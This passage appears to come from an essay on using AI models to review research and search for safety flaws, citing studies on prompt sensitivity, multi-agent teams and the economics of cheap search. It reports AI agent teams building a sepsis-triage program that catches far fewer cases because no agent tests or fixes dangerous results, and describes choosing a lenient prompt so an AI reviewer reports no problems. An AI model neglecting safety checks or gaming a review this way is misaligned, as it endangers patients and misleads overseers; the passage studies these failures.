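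These results are weak evidence that people are good at this and models are not. Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The 77% applies to pairs chosen because somebody had a clear and confident preference after a discussion, and the models had no discussion. The "right" answer is also only an expert's opinion, because nobody has carried out the proposals to see which was better. With 92 pairs, each model's score could easily be off by ten points. Still, a company that wants to replace its human reviewers with a model should have better evidence than this that the model's judgement is sound.

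Feedback seems to make a large difference. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of machine learning experiments, while a separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same score. This task also requires research judgement, but the model finds out after each experiment whether its idea worked.

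How a company words its request can also change the model's verdict. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models to pick out research proposals that experts considered unsound. With an ordinary prompt, an older open model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, flagged 5.4% of the unsound proposals and none of the sound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it flagged 55.6% of the unsound proposals but also about 26% of the sound ones.

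Suppose there is an even chance that a proposal is unsound. If the model approves it after the ordinary prompt, that chance falls only to 49%, compared with 37% after the aggressive prompt. A team that wants to finish could choose the ordinary prompt and truthfully report that an AI reviewer found no problems. Newer models may be less easily swayed, but it would still be wise to let someone outside the team write the prompt.

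### Teams in which nobody checks

Companies increasingly use several AI agents together, and dividing the work can leave no agent checking the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

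The teams' programs gave up more performance than the single agents' did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. But more capable models don't always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others.

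Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished program on real data, so they noticed fewer dangerous results. When they noticed one, they were also less likely to try to fix it. Across all the models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points. After the researchers allowed for differences in testing, noticing and fixing, it shrank to about four points and was no longer statistically significant.

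This explanation is tentative. The Claude model that labelled the agents' behaviour had information about how each run ended, which may have influenced its labels even though it had to quote evidence. On the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The study also used only Anthropic's models.

Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished system, with permission to change any file. This brought teams back to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task. On the news task, it did so for every model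 except Opus 4.6, which remained eight points behind.

A company that splits a search for flaws among hundreds of agents could easily create the same problem. Each agent might thoroughly test its own part and report that it found nothing, while the flaw lies in how the parts work together. At least one agent or person should attack the whole scheme.

### What changes when searching is cheap

In the earlier example, a flaw was 10% likely and would do $100 million of harm, and an hour of testing had a 1% chance of finding it. A developer who would bear 1% of the harm wouldn't pay $5,000 for that hour.

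Suppose an AI agent searches just as well for $4 an hour. The same selfish developer would keep searching until the chance of a flaw fell to 0.04%, which would take about 560 hours and cost roughly $2,200. The real cost would be higher because the $4 covers only the model, and people would have to check what it found. Even so, cheap search can do a lot to correct early stopping by companies that don't pay for the harm they cause.

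Searching with an AI model doesn't help with flaws the model can't detect. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the flaw, if it exists, is of a kind that this model always misses. After 560 hours without a discovery, the developer thinks the chance of a flaw is 0.04%, but it is about 3%. Running more copies of the model won't lower the actual chance, because they all miss the same things. The covariance formula implies that reviewers add most when they catch flaws that others miss.

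At that point, an hour from someone with a 1% chance of finding the hidden flaw would be worth about $32,000 to society and $320 to the developer. Both figures exceed the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers. But a developer who believes the 0.04% figure would value the hour at $4 and wouldn't hire anyone. Cheap search therefore makes overconfidence a more serious problem, because developers can more easily pay for a long series of clean tests.

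The developer could look for the blind spot by planting different kinds of flaws and recording which ones each model misses. A model from another company might be a better second searcher than another copy of the same model, though the experiments on predicting research results suggest that models from different companies can make the same errors. A person, or a tool that works in a completely different way, may help more.

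Attackers can buy the same models, so a flaw those models always miss may stay hidden until someone tries a different method or an ordinary user runs into it.
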